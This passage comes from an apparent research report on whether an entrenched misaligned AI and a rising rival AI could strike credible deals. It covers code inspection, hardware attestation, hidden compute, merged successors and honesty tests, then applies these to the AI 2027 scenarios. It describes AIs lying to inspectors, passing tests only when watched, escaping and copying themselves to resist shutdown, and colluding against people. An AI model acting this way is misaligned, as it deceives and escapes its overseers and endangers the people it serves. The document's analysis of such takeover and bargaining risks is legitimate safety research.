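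The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied mostly on how the opponent had behaved. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the copies that only maximised their score took over.

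These results are moderately encouraging about models' ability to read code, and an incumbent AI would presumably read it better than the 2025 models did. But the test programs were short and a person could follow them, and the models saw the exact code that would run. Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way.

The incumbent may not need a perfect view, though. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only probabilities about which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread.

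In the running example, a challenger that keeps a deal with a floor of 0.705 gets 0.295 of the later pots, worth 0.28 today. If it shows the incumbent a false program and isn't caught, it can later expect at least 0.48 of those pots, worth 0.456 today. If the incumbent catches the lie, it attacks at once and the challenger can expect only 0.08. The challenger therefore gains nothing on average by lying if the incumbent would catch it at least 47% of the time, or about 65% of the time if an undetected lie would let the challenger dictate terms after the shift. This covers only lies told before the shift, and the challenger could also show its true program and replace it later.

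### What hardware can prove

Remote attestation shows which program is running on a distant machine, and chip makers already sell processors that support it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware produces a signed measurement of it, and anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.

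By 2026, these protections covered the processors that run large AI models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems of several linked AI chips that encrypt the traffic between them and release their working keys only after the measurements pass verification. Performance is no longer a serious obstacle, since a figure in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) shows a slowdown of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

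Attestation could therefore show the incumbent that a particular set of weights started running on a genuine chip, but this proof has two weaknesses when the parties are enemies. First, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, chip makers have accepted less resistance to physical tampering in return for speed. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company not to open the machines, but the challenger would own the machines that the incumbent wanted to check. Second, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, the proof depends on trusting the manufacturer's signature. Anyone who controlled the manufacturer's signing keys could forge a measurement. Each side might suspect the other of having obtained them, the challenger through a government that backs it or the incumbent through its influence over chip supply.

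Even a genuine measurement identifies a program without showing what it will do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in companies, arguing that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could in theory fill this gap. Researchers can already find some of what a model represents, such as activity associated with recognising a test. But such findings fall far short of proving that a model will keep a promise decades later, in a situation neither side has foreseen.

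The challenger could avoid this difficulty by having a short program, rather than its own mind, pay the incumbent its share of each year's income. Both sides might be able to prove such a program correct, and the incumbent would then have to trust only the program and the chips it ran on. But the program would control only what people connected to it, and a stronger challenger could still seize the assets that produced the income.

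### Hidden copies and later rewrites

An incumbent that had verified one data centre would still have to worry about chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that inspectors enforcing an international agreement on AI chips could monitor known sites and track new chips, since only a few companies can make them. Finding chips that are already hidden is harder, and becomes impractical as the computing needed for a violation falls.

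Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records and other documents help, but hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips have no known owner.

A site just below the satellite limit would hold only about a two-thousandth of those chips. Even a hundred such sites would raise the challenger's chance of winning in the running example from 0.1 to only about 0.14. The greater danger is that a hidden copy, which has made no promise, could train a stronger successor or break into the bound version and change it. The challenger has the same worry about the incumbent, which might hold off while a hidden copy prepared an attack.

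The hardest problem is probably that the challenger could be rewritten later. The incumbent could ask for a new measurement every day, and a missing or altered one would reveal a change. But once the challenger was stronger, the incumbent could do little with this information, because a strike would then be worth only 0.32 to it. To prevent the incumbent from attacking now, the arrangement must either make a later rewrite impossible or ensure a punishment that doesn't depend on the incumbent's own strength.

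Several proposals would make secret rewrites harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a data centre as evidence of what it computed, though this doesn't address undeclared computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a party is following limits on AI research, including some for finding secret projects. An agreement that barred the challenger from developing a new version of itself would need similar checks.

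Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI through its hardware and found that those most needed to verify treaties were the least mature. These include chips that count their own computations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. He cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough. If the shift takes a year, as in the running example, they will come too late. If it takes ten years, they might arrive in time, but the incumbent would have to decide whether to attack before they existed.

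Ansari argues that such hardware needs only to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, not make it impossible. This standard suits countries that can respond to a violation, but an incumbent that had already lost its advantage could do little with the evidence.

### Inspection without exposing weaknesses

Inspecting the challenger's code thoroughly would probably reveal how to attack it. A challenger that allowed this while it was weak might therefore make a strike against it more likely to succeed.

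*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this problem with two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong or weak. If it is strong, the second country could prove this by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would not risk a sneak attack on a guess, but it would attack if it knew the right place. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, receive an offer too low to accept and go to war.

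Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and the challenger's true chance of winning is 0.3 but the incumbent believes it is 0.1. The challenger would reject an offer of 0.15, because it expects 0.24 from a war. If proving its strength also revealed a flaw that cut its chance to 0.05, fighting would be worth only 0.04 to it. So it keeps quiet and the two fight, although both would do better if the incumbent took 0.75 and the challenger 0.25.

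In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side commits to a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program commits to revealing its own and to carrying out the agreed deal. Otherwise, the program reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that such programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if the others punished it while keeping their information hidden. This includes all the efficient outcomes that meet this condition, where no player could do better without another doing worse.

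The incumbent could use the same method to check the challenger's code. It would run its inspection program in a protected environment, where the program would read the challenger's files and report only whether they passed. Neither side would see the other's secrets, but both would have to trust the hardware, and the challenger would have to confirm that the program sent nothing else.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or their models' source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. In the running example, both sides already know the odds, so even perfect disclosure could help only by making a binding promise easier to check.

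### Building a successor together

Wei Dai suggests in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) that two AIs might avoid the need for lasting promises by merging, as two companies can do instead of trading with each other. The AIs could together build a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their resources. Each would have to check the new AI only while they were building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying the code of an existing AI.

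A merger would appeal to the incumbent because it would leave no rising rival. The successor would own everything, so the challenger would have no growing power that it could use to break the deal. The challenger's ability to rewrite itself later wouldn't matter, as long as the original systems had handed over everything and shut down. The incumbent would still have to rule out hidden copies and hidden chips, because a copy that survived the merger could try to take control of the successor. The two AIs would also have to hand over their resources at the same time, or in stages small enough that neither could gain by stopping halfway.

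Dai considers a variation in which AIs replace their goals with a shared one instead of building a third system. A trusted third party could check that each AI kept the agreement, but he asks who would play that role when only two AIs remained. The incumbent and the challenger would have this problem from the start.

A weighted average can also produce a result that neither side expects. Suppose the successor gives a weight of 0.85 to the incumbent's goals and 0.15 to the challenger's, and both sides value each extra unit of resources equally. Each unit spent on the incumbent's goals adds 0.85 to the successor's score, while each unit spent on the challenger's adds 0.15, so the successor would spend everything on the incumbent's goals.

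*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a similar problem. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% made into staples. A merged AI would pursue whichever goal was slightly easier to achieve, so the AI with the harder goal would refuse to merge. That AI would agree only if the merger gave its goal close to an even chance, for instance by a coin toss. But an AI that followed standard decision theory would not value a coin toss above the better of the two outcomes. Dai concludes that rational AIs might agree to build a successor that is irrational by that theory's standards.

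The simplest remedy for the incumbent and the challenger is probably to have the successor divide resources in fixed shares, or to draw lots before they settle its goals. In the running example, people would prefer a guaranteed 15% of the resources to a 15% chance of getting all of them if they cared more about avoiding total loss than about gaining more.

In Dai's other example, two AIs disagree about the combination to a locked safe. Each is 90% sure of a different combination and would pay to try it if it acted alone. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and might decide that neither was worth trying, so both AIs would refuse to merge. An incumbent and a challenger that disagreed strongly about the future could each prefer independence for the same reason.

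The hardest part may be building a successor with the intended goals. If the incumbent expects 0.85 from a successor that works as planned and nothing from one that doesn't, it should attack unless it thinks the successor has more than about an 85% chance of working. The challenger would need only about a 53% chance, because it expects so little from a war. Commenters on Dai's ideas have also pointed out that an AI's goals may be spread through a neural network in a way that is difficult to formalise, which would make them hard to average with another AI's.

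In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out a further problem for aligned AIs. An AI that people can shut down or change seemingly can't merge with one that people can't control this way. If the merged AI accepted human correction, people could later remove the incumbent's goals from it, and if it didn't, people would lose control over the system that held all their resources.

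### When commitments collide

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause war. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that bargain over a resource in two phases. In the first, each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, learn about the other's commitments or deliberately avoid learning about them, and prepare in other ways. The second phase begins once each knows which program the other has committed to. They then either make compatible demands or follow their plans for what to do if bargaining fails, which may include fighting.

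A program might demand everything if it can prove the other would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. Each side may want to commit early to a high demand so that the other has to adapt. The danger is that both will commit before either learns that the other has.

Suppose binding promises have become possible in the running example, so both sides would rather accept any deal that gives the incumbent between 0.72 and 0.92 of the prize than fight. Each side can lock in a moderate or a tough demand. If both demands are moderate, the two sides split the prize at the midpoint, with 0.82 for the incumbent and 0.18 for the challenger. A tough incumbent demands 0.90, and a tough challenger demands 0.26. A moderate side accepts a tough side's demand, but two tough demands add up to more than the whole prize and lead to war.

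If the challenger is moderate, the incumbent gains 0.08 by being tough. If the challenger is tough, the incumbent gets 0.72 from war instead of 0.74 from giving way. It therefore does better to be tough unless it thinks the challenger is more than 80% likely to be tough, and the same is true of the challenger. If each thought the other equally likely to be tough or moderate, both would lock in tough demands and fight. Even if each side predicted the other correctly and chose at random, as the theory of such games suggests when neither can observe the other first, each would be tough 80% of the time and war would follow 64% of the time.

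The ability to commit still helps in the running example, because war is certain without it. But if the challenger's strength were fixed, a deal would always have been possible, and the ability to commit would add a new danger.

Conditional commitments can reduce that danger. DiGiovanni's list of capabilities includes a renegotiation clause that is separate from an AI's main demands. If both sides' programs contained this clause, it might replace a war with the lottery that Powell describes. When both sides made tough demands, the incumbent would then expect 0.90 instead of 0.72, and the challenger 0.10 instead of 0.08. Each side would have to verify in advance that the other would accept losing the lottery.

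An AI might also refuse to learn about its rival's commitments, so that the rival couldn't influence it by committing first. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the rival might do the same. It is especially risky for the challenger, since an incumbent that can't tell what commitments the challenger has made has reason to assume there are none.

DiGiovanni's agents can delay a full commitment while they think or develop better ways to make one. But in the running example, a long negotiation would benefit the challenger, which would be stronger by the end, so the incumbent would probably set a deadline and attack if the challenger missed it.

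DiGiovanni's model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information, so it can't show whether the incumbent would believe the challenger. It does show that even if the incumbent did, the two would still have to agree on terms, and they might not have much time.

### Whether honesty can replace verification

An aligned challenger might keep its word because its developers trained it to be honest. If the incumbent could be sure of this, it would have much less to check, because it could ask the challenger whether hidden copies existed and whether it meant to keep the deal after it became stronger. Such a challenger would keep its promise even though it could gain 0.185 of the future by breaking it.

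The incumbent would have to confirm that the training had worked. Proof of how the developers trained the model would help, but the same training can produce either an AI that values honesty or one that is honest only when it expects to be checked. The difference might not show until the challenger was strong enough to break a promise safely.

Tests provide limited evidence because a dishonest AI may recognise them. Suppose the incumbent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the challenger is honest, and that a dishonest one would pass each test 90% of the time. After ten passes, the incumbent should put the chance of honesty at about 74%, which would be enough to support a floor of 0.8. If a dishonest challenger would pass 99% of the time, ten passes raise the chance only to about 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as we saw, often recognised artificial scenarios, so the second case may be more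 realistic for capable systems.

Honesty also may not be enough to make the challenger keep this promise. Its developers might train it never to lie to people, but not consider promises to a misaligned AI that had threatened to attack. Even an AI that never lied could make a promise sincerely and later break it because it decided that circumstances had changed. The incumbent would want the challenger to keep its promises even when breaking them would help people, and developers might hesitate to train an AI to do that.

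### Promises that people can overrule

Many approaches to AI safety try to keep AIs correctable, meaning that people can shut them down or retrain them. A correctable challenger's promise lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to. They could train a new version that would not feel bound by the promise, or order the present one to take back the resources. An honest challenger would have to admit this if the incumbent asked.

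Suppose the deal promises the incumbent 0.8 of each pot after the shift, but each year there is some chance that people will permanently overrule the deal and leave the incumbent with 0.52. The incumbent prefers peace only if that chance is below about 2.5% a year, a rate at which the deal would last forty years on average. Raising the promised share to 0.9 would let the incumbent accept a yearly risk of up to about 5%, but it would also give people more reason to break the deal.

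People could make the promise more credible by giving up the ability to correct the challenger, at least on this subject. That would be dangerous if the challenger's training had gone wrong in a way they hadn't noticed. They could perhaps protect only the promise from retraining and leave everything else open to correction. But nobody yet knows how to isolate one commitment in a neural network, and the incumbent would worry that changes elsewhere might weaken the promise.

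The incumbent would therefore have to consider whether people would keep their side of a deal. AI safety researchers have discussed a related question: whether people could make deals with early misaligned AIs too weak to take control themselves. Under one proposal, such an AI would reveal its misalignment or help make later systems safe, and in return people would set aside resources for its goals. The proposal's main difficulty is that the AI has to believe people will keep their promise.

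An AI has good reasons to doubt offers from people. It isn't a legal person, so it can't sue if people break the contract. It may forget a negotiation that people remember, and people can use whatever it revealed against it. Developers also experiment with training false facts into their models, so an AI that remembers hearing about a generous offer can't be sure the offer exists. A larger offer compensates for some of this doubt, but an implausibly large one may create more.

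Researchers have suggested several remedies. A foundation could hold the money, with trustees required to serve the AI's interests, so that the AI wouldn't have to trust the company that trained it. People could pay part of the reward early, as long as the AI spent it harmlessly. They could also wait for better tools before making a final judgement on whether the AI had cooperated, though this would suit only an AI that was willing to wait. Rewarding good behaviour without requiring a confession would further reduce the AI's risk.

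These remedies would work much better for a weak AI than for an entrenched incumbent. An AI that has a 1% chance of taking control and gets nothing otherwise should prefer a promise of 2% of future resources if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to keep it. The incumbent can get 0.72 from a strike, so people would have to promise it most of the world's future resources, and that promise would be hard to believe. No foundation could hold that much without becoming a power in its own right.

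The incumbent has some advantages over a weak AI. It can keep its own records of a negotiation and could use its own sources to check whether an offer was real. It could also check whether people had repeatedly paid what they owed to earlier AIs that could no longer help or harm them. If they had, that would be evidence that they keep such promises. But those payments would have been small, while the incumbent would be asking people to keep giving up more than two-thirds of everything.

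## Two published scenarios put through the tests

Nobody has seen an entrenched AI bargain with a rising rival, but forecasters have written scenarios in which something similar happens. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to two different endings. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the same group, starts from similar premises but gives OpenBrain close American competitors and lets OpenBrain's misaligned AI resist a shutdown.

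A scenario illustrates a line of reasoning and is not evidence of what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their scenario guesswork. The 2026 scenario ends in a deal, but its author thought the deal could plausibly collapse into world war. The author chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model.

To judge a case like these, we can ask the following questions in order.

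1. Is the rival gaining in relative terms? If not, there is no preventive motive, and the danger comes from surprise or misjudgement.
2. What would a strike cost now, and what would it cost later? The answer needs the odds and the damage at each date, for the least destructive attack that would work.
3. Does the shift in power exceed the surplus from avoiding war? If so, no deal survives without an outside guarantee. If not, a deal can survive, provided the declining side gets good enough terms later.
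4. What does the declining side know about its rival's strength, growth and aims?
5. What floor is it promised?
6. What makes that floor hold once the rival is stronger?

The stories give almost no odds, so we assume most of the numbers below. As in the running example, we assume that a war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift takes a year and the discount factor is 0.95.

### An incumbent that gives up

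In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is the closest match to an incumbent facing an aligned successor. By September 2027 it does the company's AI research, handles its cybersecurity and is secretly trying to align the next model to itself. After a warning from researchers leaks, an oversight committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests.

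In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, catches isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the system down. It then trains a series of more transparent models. Safer-2, which is aligned, roughly matches Agent-4 by January 2028, and Safer-4 is vastly smarter than any human by April.

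Agent-4 has strong reasons to fight. Its replacement will overtake it within months, its copies are losing the ability to coordinate, and no one has promised it anything. Even so, waiting for the committee's vote may be its best option. Suppose that a revolt before the vote has a 0.2 chance of success, that a favourable vote gives Agent-4 a 0.9 chance of eventually taking control, and that an unfavourable vote leaves it with nothing. It should then wait if it thinks a favourable vote is more than about 22% likely, which is plausible given how divided the committee is. After it loses the vote, Agent-4 has nothing to lose by revolting, but its copies can no longer plan together.

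That reasoning is weaker if Agent-4 can prepare for defeat without starting a revolt. In the 2026 scenario, it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights before the warning leaks, and it later copies itself to cloud providers and cryptocurrency-mining farms. Commenting on that scenario, Kokotajlo admits that *AI 2027* is flawed because its Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thinks it would probably have found some way to resist. A promise to leave Agent-4 something might have made resistance less attractive, but OpenBrain makes no such promise in either story.

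### Three bargains between rival AIs

The 2026 scenario and both endings of *AI 2027* lead to a bargain between AIs on opposite sides of the Pacific. In all three, the declining side is already weaker, unlike the incumbent in the running example.

| Bargain | Declining side and its rival | Declining side's chance of winning, now and in a year | Value of a strike | Peace on the best terms | Peace if the rival dictates terms |
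|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | DeepCent-2 against Agent-5 | 0.10, then 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | DeepCent-2 against Safer-4 | 0.17, then 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2026 scenario | Agent-4 and Deep-2 against Elara-3 | 0.10, then 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Only two of these chances have a basis in the texts, and the rest are guesses. In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned AIs put their own chance of taking over at 10%. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times its rival's compute, so DeepCent-2's chance is about 0.17 if each side's chance equals its share of effective compute.

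On these numbers, the shift in power never exceeds the surplus, because a side with so little chance of winning has little power left to lose. Peace is therefore possible in every row. But a strike is always worth more than peace on dictated terms, so each declining AI still has reason to attack unless something secures its share.

### Agent-5 and DeepCent-2

In the race ending, Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's compute and advises most senior American officials. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, with different goals from Agent-5's, and recognises what Agent-5 is doing. Early in 2028 they agree to support each other against people, and each persuades its own government to build more weapons. In 2029 they propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. People believe it will serve both nations, but it inherits the two AIs' values, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

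Agent-5 has no preventive motive, because its rival is falling behind. DeepCent was two months behind in October 2027 and three in November. DeepCent-2, not Agent-5, should worry about being cheated. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain what protects it between the first agreement and the arrival of Consensus-1, while Agent-5 becomes wildly superintelligent. They say only that the AIs didn't want to fight each other. If DeepCent-2 were catching up instead, and its chance of winning were about to rise from 0.1 to 0.6, Agent-5 would be in the position of the incumbent in the running example and would attack rather than make a deal.

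People are not a party to this deal, and it guarantees them no minimum share. By the time the AIs make the deal, both governments have given them so much control over the military and the economy that people have little left to bargain with.

### Safer-4 and DeepCent-2

The slowdown ending is closer to this report's subject because the rising side, Safer-4, is aligned with its American overseers. Safer-4 has more compute, and American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent's progress by about 40%. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China and asks what it can have. It wants compute, resources and interesting research tasks for ever. Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also help to overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more.

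Kokotajlo and colleagues give no exact split. On the assumptions in the table, DeepCent-2 would prefer a permanent deal to a strike if it got a little over 0.13 of everything, so a fifth would be enough. Without a way to secure that share, it could expect only 0.09 under dictated terms and should attack.

If fighting destroyed less than about 6% of the prize, DeepCent-2 would do better to attack than to accept even the best terms the balance of power allowed. Losses could be that low in this scenario. *AI 2027* notes that Agent-5 would lose only a tiny fraction of its reachable future by colonising space a few years later, and DeepCent-2 might take a similar view of a war that mostly delayed its expansion.

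Seven months earlier, in December 2027, China had considered going to war if it couldn't get a mutual slowdown. The two countries' AIs were then about equally capable, but China feared that America's compute would give it an insurmountable lead. The governments neither agreed nor fought, and the story gives no reason for China's restraint. If China expected its chance of winning to fall to 0.05, a strike in December would have been better than even the best peace if its chance then was above about 0.35. If it expected America to dictate terms, a chance above 0.11 would have been enough. Perhaps its leaders weren't sure that they would fall behind, since they still hoped for a quick alignment method that would keep DeepCent competitive.

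What people know depends on what their AIs tell them. Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public peace treaty, which is a decoy. American diplomats had earlier offered to prove that DeepCent-2 was misaligned if they could examine its weights, but the Chinese suspected a trick and refused. They instead ran American-designed tests on their own machines, and the tests found nothing wrong.

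### Elara-3 and two misaligned rivals

In the 2026 scenario, OpenBrain's competitors merge, and their AI, Elara-3, is aligned. Agent-4 has escaped and persuaded more than a dozen governments to run it. DeepCent's Deep-2, which is also misaligned, has gained great influence in China. In early November 2027 China leads in capability, but the United States has far more compute. By December Elara-3 has narrowly overtaken its rivals, and the misaligned AIs expect to fall further behind. They have built up conventional and biological weapons, and a drone attack on an American-owned data centre has failed to start the wider war they wanted.

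They then offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter to use on behalf of the United States and its allies.

These terms are surprisingly generous to the weaker side. If the misaligned AIs had only a 10% chance of winning and a war destroyed a fifth of the prize, Elara-3 could expect 0.72 of the original prize from fighting, and the misaligned AIs should have accepted anything above 0.08. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why Elara-3 settles for 0.25. It hates the death and destruction of war, and, like the people it represents, it would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything.

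Either reason works only if it is strong. Elara-3 would need to think a war would destroy about 72% of what it values, or people would need to have no use for more than about 0.28 of the universe. If Elara-3 thought a war would destroy 60%, it could expect 0.36 from fighting and should reject the split. The misaligned AIs could still get a smaller share, but insisting on three-quarters would lead to war instead of a deal. Kokotajlo also doubts the outcome, which he finds a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, though he adds that such events are quite common in the group's war games.

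How much destruction Elara-3 expects depends on what it believes about its rivals' weapons. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project site pointed out that the misaligned AIs have to show Elara-3 that they are as powerful as they claim, which conflicts with their need to hide their weapons programme. The scenario doesn't explain how their message confirms Elara-3's suspicions. The same reader wondered why other countries would sign the treaty, since they don't know about the secret division of space and might ask why the United States was giving up its advantage.

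### Holding the deal together for a year

Elara-3's rivals also need protection while engineers build Consensus-1 and the chips to run it, which the AIs expect to take nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so nobody can train a stronger model. Inspectors check the data centres, and there is mass surveillance to detect more biological weapons.

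These measures stop Elara-3 from growing, so the misaligned AIs have less to gain from an early attack. This is the most fully explained commitment device in either scenario, but hidden compute could weaken it. Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden compute below 5% of the total. With only a tenth of all compute still running, hidden chips could provide up to half as much compute as the declared chips still running, and their owners could use them for training. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly warn that in any shutdown, the side better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage over time.

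The arrangement also depends on governments keeping their economies short of computing for months. If the White House decided in the sixth month to turn its data centres back on, the misaligned AIs would have to attack at once or lose their chance. Friedman makes a related criticism of the AI Futures Project's later proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that outside evaluators could make up for some of a government's missing expertise, but could not give it legal authority or the capacity to enforce rules, or ease its commitment problems.

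### What Consensus-1 has to do

All three bargains end with Consensus-1. The 2026 scenario's author borrowed it from *AI 2027* after trying two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and he couldn't say whether the cause was a lack of imagination or something true about the world.

The slowdown ending describes the device in most detail. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design an AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty, and chips that can run nothing else. The two countries then replace their old chips in step, starting with the most important. If America broke the deal when the work was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own machines that already enforced the treaty, as well as everything China had. If America had started with five times China's compute, its chance of winning would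 fall from 0.83 to about 0.58. Neither side has to find every hidden chip, because the treaty's AIs would search for them.

*AI 2027* admits that nobody could build such a system today, but argues that it will be easy once people have solved alignment, because an AI that can be aligned to a company's rules can be aligned to a treaty. In the story, though, the evidence that alignment is solved consists mostly of tests and arguments that AIs wrote.

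The weaker side also has to check a design that a much more capable opponent helped to write. Vitalik Buterin (2025) observes in *My response to AI 2027* that most critics of *AI 2027* focus on its fast timelines, but Gatlen raises this problem in writing about the race ending. If Agent-5 is far more powerful, DeepCent's AI can't tell whether Agent-5 is deceiving it about their joint successor, and might demand more compensation for the risk than Agent-5 would give.

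The slowdown ending has the same weakness. Suppose Consensus-1 would give DeepCent-2 a fifth of everything if it worked as promised, but only 0.04, DeepCent-2's value for war after the shift, if Safer-4 had hidden a flaw in the design. DeepCent-2 should then accept the deal only if it thinks the design is at least 58% likely to be sound, and otherwise attack. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how it could reach that confidence.

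Gatlen also doubts that two AIs could combine their values. He guesses there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values accurately, and in that time people might notice or a stronger model might appear. This objection applies mainly to the race ending, in which Consensus-1 inherits both AIs' values. An AI that only enforces a written division of resources, as in the slowdown ending, doesn't need to share anyone's values, though its designers must still make it reliably obey the treaty.

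Gatlen suggests a lottery instead, much like the one Powell describes. In his example, open competition destroys both AIs 50% of the time, Agent-5 wins 40% of the time and DeepCent's AI wins 10%. If they agreed to delete one of them at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survived, both would double their chances of surviving. But he admits that the lottery has the same commitment problem, since no stronger party exists to enforce the result.

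Dai's worry about merged AIs that people can't correct applies even to a reliable Consensus-1, because its duty to the treaty overrides later orders and attempts to retrain it. People in the 2026 scenario who regretted giving up three-quarters of the universe would have no way to change the terms.
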